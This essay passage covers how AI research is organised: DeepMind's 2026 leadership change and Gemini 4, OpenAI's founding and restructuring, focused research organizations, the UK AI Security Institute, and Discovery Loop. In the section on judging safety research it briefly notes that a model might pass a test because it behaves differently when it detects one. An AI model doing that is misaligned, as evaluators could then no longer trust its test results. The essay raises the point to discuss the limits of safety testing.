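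Despite the faster pace, the next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was well behind its June target by August 2026. By then Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders and a co-inventor of the transformer, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper had gone to Anthropic. When Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on 5 August, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and now reports to Pichai. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his departure the same day. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5%, Nolan reported.

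In staff notes published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), both men said Hassabis wanted to concentrate on AGI and science. He would advise the Gemini teams and spend more time on Isomorphic Labs. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) describes two competing accounts of the decision. One matches the official version and adds that Hassabis had been handing over Gemini and other consumer work for about a year. The other begins in 2024, when Google's image generator embarrassed the company and Hassabis demanded and got more control. If he still had that control in 2026, he was partly responsible for the delays. Hassabis's note fits the first account better, because he wrote that the Gemini models had been in Kavukcuoglu's hands "for a while".

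Kavukcuoglu is also a scientist, who joined DeepMind in its early years, started its deep learning team and led the work on its Atari-playing program. But he now oversees Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app, and he works from California. DeepMind's researchers in London no longer have the protection of a chief executive whose main interest is science, or of an ocean between them and the product managers.

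### Gemini 4 and the number theory results

Google's models recovered quickly. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and had no chance of catching up. At the end of September Google began giving selected customers Gemini 4 Argon, its first large proprietary model in more than seven months. Argon equalled OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index, which combines several tests of ability (*Gemini 4 Argon*, Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place in late October (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, Artificial Analysis, 2026). By mid-November the fourth model in seven weeks, Gemini 4 Neon, was third behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, Artificial Analysis, 2026).

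Kavukcuoglu gave his own explanation in an interview at the end of November, which the Chinese news agency Cailian (财联社) summarized in *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026). He credited AI systems that help improve themselves and investments that Google had decided on six or seven months earlier. Those decisions date from the spring, when Hassabis was still chief executive, so the August reorganization can't be the whole explanation. Kavukcuoglu said the departures were normal for the field and had not affected the work. He called staying at the frontier the top priority and AGI the "north star". He also helps decide how Google divides its AI chips among its businesses, and long-term research projects have to compete for those chips with Gemini and paying customers.

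Some long-term research is clearly doing well. In early December DeepMind posted two papers in number theory, 261 pages in all. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this rule fails in some larger number systems. Mathematicians measure the failure with the class group. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how these groups behave on average. One of their predictions is that, for systems built from the square root of a negative number and any odd prime p, the class group has on average exactly two elements that give the identity when p copies are combined. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved this for p = 3 in 1971, but nobody had shown even that the average was finite for p = 5.

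DeepMind proved the case of 5. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that two systems of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work, and that one of them wrote the main theorems in a form a computer could check. The only human collaborator was Carlo Pagano, a Concordia University mathematician who was visiting DeepMind.

This makes it hard to argue that products have simply displaced science at Google. The model that Google sells is now also a research tool, so money spent on the product improves the tool as well. Pagano needed access to Gemini, whereas AlphaFold took about 20 people several years. But mathematics suits this approach unusually well, because a computer can check a proof without new data. Biologists still have to run experiments, and a general model may not replace a team that spends years on one problem.

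Product work has displaced the separate laboratory that Hassabis thought he was protecting when he sold DeepMind to Google. It is too early to tell whether product work has also displaced projects like AlphaFold. AlphaFold took more than four years to produce its decisive result, so if Google stopped launching such projects in 2026, outsiders might not notice until about 2030.

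## Other organizations that combine research and startup methods

OpenAI, DeepMind's best-known rival, began with a similar mix of research ambition and startup methods. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI regardless, so it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. Google had owned DeepMind for more than a year. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought many of the field's best fifty or so people would join. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, while the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

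Hassabis had wanted his own Manhattan Project to be the only one, and Altman was proposing a second, which became OpenAI. In their emails about the proposal, Altman and Musk treated DeepMind as a competitor, never as a model, so the resemblance between the two organizations is an outside observer's interpretation.

### OpenAI's non-profit and its need for money

A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The lab would start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building. A foundation would own whatever they built, and five people would decide how to use it "for the good of the world". For the five, Altman suggested Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself, according to Habryka's *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*.

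The most original part of the plan was the pay. Researchers would receive a competitive salary and a stake in YC, so they could become rich without owning part of the laboratory they worked in. Altman wanted their gains to be "uncorrelated to what they build", because a researcher with shares in an AI system has a reason to release it early. Musk agreed to everything in June, but by November he had doubts and told Altman in an email that combining YC stock with a non-profit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". He preferred an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes this email. OpenAI chose the emails it published to support its side of the lawsuit, but they are still better evidence of what the founders thought at the time than their later statements.

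Competition for talent made OpenAI's hiring plan more expensive before the organization opened. The founders had intended to offer a base salary of $175,000. Business Insider reports that on 11 December 2015, Altman told the others that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone they had recruited. He asked whether they would object to adding $100,000 to $200,000 a year to each person's pay.

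Computers cost much more than people, but in February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that large clusters of machines played "a less important role". By June 2017 he had changed his mind. He explained that until recently a big cluster had only let a laboratory run many small experiments at once, which gave it little advantage, so a university group could compete with Google. New techniques, he said, let hundreds of processors work together on a single experiment a hundred times larger. He attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly.

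A month later, Sutskever argued that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from systems that took seven to ten days to train. In his view, if an experiment takes longer, researchers struggle to keep all the details in their heads and improve on it, so the speed of a laboratory's computers limits what its staff can discover. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and thought that AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in total.

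Sutskever, a rival, also estimated DeepMind's computing power in his email. He believed DeepMind allotted about 50 processors to each researcher and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. He had also heard that heavy use at Google Brain reduced DeepMind's quota. This is second-hand, but it fits what Hassabis said in 2026 about gaining computing power through the merger with Google Brain.

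OpenAI's founders agreed in the summer of 2017 that they needed a for-profit company, then fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and hold a majority of the shares. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, replied that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could do the same. Nine minutes later Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the two men made a firm commitment to stay. DeepMind's founders had found it hard to bargain with Alphabet because it was their only backer, and OpenAI, as a non-profit with one very large donor, had a similar problem.

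A few weeks before Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, Brockman told him that some people were willing to donate but that there was a "very large appetite" to invest. In December 2018, Musk warned that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019, OpenAI set up a company that the non-profit controlled and that limited what investors could earn. The company has since become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated mission alongside the owners' profits.

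OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents the company's restructuring as continuity, because the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. But according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the Foundation owned 26% in May 2026, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The article describes OpenAI as in practice "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original structure.

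OpenAI shared DeepMind's long-term goal, its pursuit of the best researchers and its urgency. DeepMind had a corporate owner, whereas OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity, until the cost of computers led them to seek investors. They also cared less about academic habits. "We don't encourage paper writing," Brockman told Musk in January 2018, a year after Hassabis had advertised how much DeepMind published.

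### Focused research organizations

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who once worked at DeepMind, proposed a much cheaper version of its model called a focused research organization. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, which he published in Nature in 2022 with Gamick and four other co-authors, describes the design. Scientists, engineers and executives work full-time on one problem for about five years, and then the organization closes. It moves at a startup's speed but has a nearer goal than DeepMind, and costs $20 million to $100 million in total.

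The founders set milestones in advance, such as a tenfold improvement in the resolution of a measuring system, or a fixed amount of data. Anyone with the right instruments can check a goal like that, unlike AGI. But the organizers must know at the start what they want to build, so the design is better for making research tools than for open-ended science.

These organizations exist to make tools and data that other scientists can use, and they have no product to sell. The Federation of American Scientists, which promotes this model, argues that existing institutions neglect such work because universities give little credit for large team projects that may not produce a publishable result, and companies can't profit from something they give away.

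AlphaFold depended on the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures. A focused research organization would be better suited to building the next such archive than the next AlphaFold.

Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to set up and support these projects. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, they argue that existing well-funded research centres are badly placed to assemble a mixed team of scientists and engineers quickly when someone identifies a new gap.

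One of Convergent's projects, E11 Bio, is developing cheaper ways to map the brain's wiring. In 2025 its researchers described a method called PRISM, which gives neurons different combinations of proteins so that software can tell them apart and follow their branches with fewer mistakes. Convergent also hosts the team that maintains Lean, the proof-checking software behind DeepMind's December 2026 results in number theory. The Lean team planned from the start to become self-sustaining within about five years. Users of any useful tool still need someone to maintain it after the project's money runs out.

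Marblestone had worked at DeepMind, but in an article from MIT he traces the idea to his experience trying to start large brain-mapping projects with Sam Rodriques, Andrew Payne and Ed Boyden. UIDP (2025), an outside organization that promotes partnerships between universities and industry, described the design as a mixture of "academia, philanthropy, and start-up culture". That is close to Hassabis's formula, with philanthropy in place of Google.

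### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government tried something similar with public money. In April 2023 the technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI". Two months later ministers put him in charge of a new AI taskforce with £100 million. Hogarth called the taskforce "a start-up inside government" in his first progress report, published that September (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, 2023).

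Ian Hogarth's model for the AI Foundation Model Taskforce was the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* promised him "the same agility and delegated authority". For the Vaccine Taskforce, this had meant a protected budget, fast approval from ministers and permission to take risks with public money, according to British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*. Officials normally have to justify each large purchase in advance, which is slow when what they are studying changes every few months.

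DeepMind appears in Hogarth's report mainly as a competitor for staff. He wanted to give government researchers the same resources for safety work that they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. These researchers would test the most capable models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Hogarth argued that a neutral body had to do this because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". The institute's goal is therefore to provide a continuing public service, with no end point comparable to building AGI or predicting protein structures.

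Hogarth hired quickly. He wrote in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that by his second report, in late October 2023, the research team had tripled and its members had 150 years of experience in frontier AI between them. He had also signed up 11 partner organizations, and his staff had helped establish Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. These figures are good evidence of speed but weak evidence about the research, which had barely begun.

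The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In 2025 it advertised senior research jobs paying up to about £145,000, roughly half of it a special allowance for technical staff. This pay is generous for the civil service, but well below what DeepMind reportedly paid new PhDs. Instead, the institute can offer researchers the chance to test several companies' models, sometimes before release. Its researchers published Inspect, a free program for running such tests, in May 2024, and had evaluated more than 30 models by the end of 2025.

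This access is also the institute's weak point. The companies gave it voluntarily, so the institute has a reason to soften its criticism of them. Government funding means Hogarth's successors don't have to please investors, but ministers can change the institute's purpose. When they renamed it in 2025, they said it would focus on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

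### Judging whether safety research helps

The Vaccine Taskforce's managers could count doses, an advantage Hogarth could not copy. A safety institute can count the models it has tested, but if no disaster follows, nobody knows whether the tests helped. Safety researchers have few measures as clear as a game score or CASP, and the ones they have may be misleading. A model might pass a test because it is safe, because the test is too easy, or because it behaves differently when it detects a test.

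John Wentworth, an independent safety researcher, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* (2024) that most alignment researchers had drifted towards problems on which they could show progress and away from the harder ones that matter most. On this view, startup habits make the drift worse, because a manager who reviews projects every six months will tend to keep the ones with results, and in safety research those may be the easy ones.

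Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) had made the opposite case a year earlier, arguing that safety methods are very hard to plan in advance and that researchers need to develop them by trial and error on large models. AlphaFold partly supports both sides. Jumper's team needed constant feedback, but the feedback was useful because CASP measured what biologists wanted to know. Safety researchers can easily copy the frequent reviews, but finding a measure as good as CASP is much harder, and without one Wentworth's worry seems justified.

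Independent groups face a related difficulty with funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has long paid for a large share of safety research outside companies. A group that loses the confidence of its main funder may not find another, which encourages its researchers to choose projects that the funder already understands. Defenders of this arrangement usually argue that a patient foundation gives researchers more freedom than a company with customers. DeepMind's history partly supports this, but it also shows that a funder's patience can end, as Google's did after ChatGPT appeared.

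Pressure for quick results is harder to avoid in testing than in other safety work, because an evaluation the institute finishes after a model's release can't influence the decision to release it. Hogarth titled one section of his first report "Moving fast matters". That emphasis on speed is reasonable for a testing body, though it leaves slower questions, such as what a good test would look like, to people with more time.

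### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research. His co-founders were Sanjay Ghemawat, a senior Google engineer; Quoc Le, who had co-founded Google Brain; and Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president at DeepMind. Dean and Vinyals had been leading the technical work on Gemini. The idea was only weeks old, and the company had no staff or office, according to *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026).

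Dean told the New York Times why he wanted to work outside a public company: "We might make decisions that are not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests." In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Axios took this to mean more room for scientific discovery. Dean was leaving Google to get away from the pressures of running a public company, which Hassabis had partly sought to avoid by selling DeepMind to Google twelve years earlier.

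Dean still has ties to Alphabet, which is an investor in Discovery Loop and, Nolan reported, would also supply its computing. On 2 December Dean announced a first funding round of $1.2 billion, led by the venture capital firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures. More than 200 individuals also invested, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

The company's AI agents are meant to propose an experiment, run it, study the results and try again, with thousands of experiments running at once. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, reports that they will start with the company's own machine learning and later move on to problems such as better medicines and cheaper solar energy. This order makes sense because an agent can test a change to a program in minutes, while a chemist may need weeks to test a new material.

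Dean, the company's founder, writes in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that it has 43 staff and has run more than 5,000 of these automated cycles. He also writes that each person is at least ten times as productive as people he has seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he does not name. The post is partly a job advertisement, and the productivity claim is worth little without the metrics.

Dean also praises what a small team can do with "an ambitious mission, the right resources, and the freedom to create". This description includes all four parts of the hybrid model, but he does not mention DeepMind, and after 27 years at Google he had little need to borrow the idea from Hassabis. The academic side is less visible so far. Dean has shared early results with a small group of companies, but he mentions no papers in his post, though the company is only four months old and may not have written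 any yet.

Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion may not last long. At the rate DeepMind came to spend in London under Google, it would last little more than a year. Discovery Loop pays far fewer salaries, but running thousands of experiments at once takes a great deal of computing. Dean will probably have to raise more money from investors, or find paying customers, well before his agents produce a new medicine.
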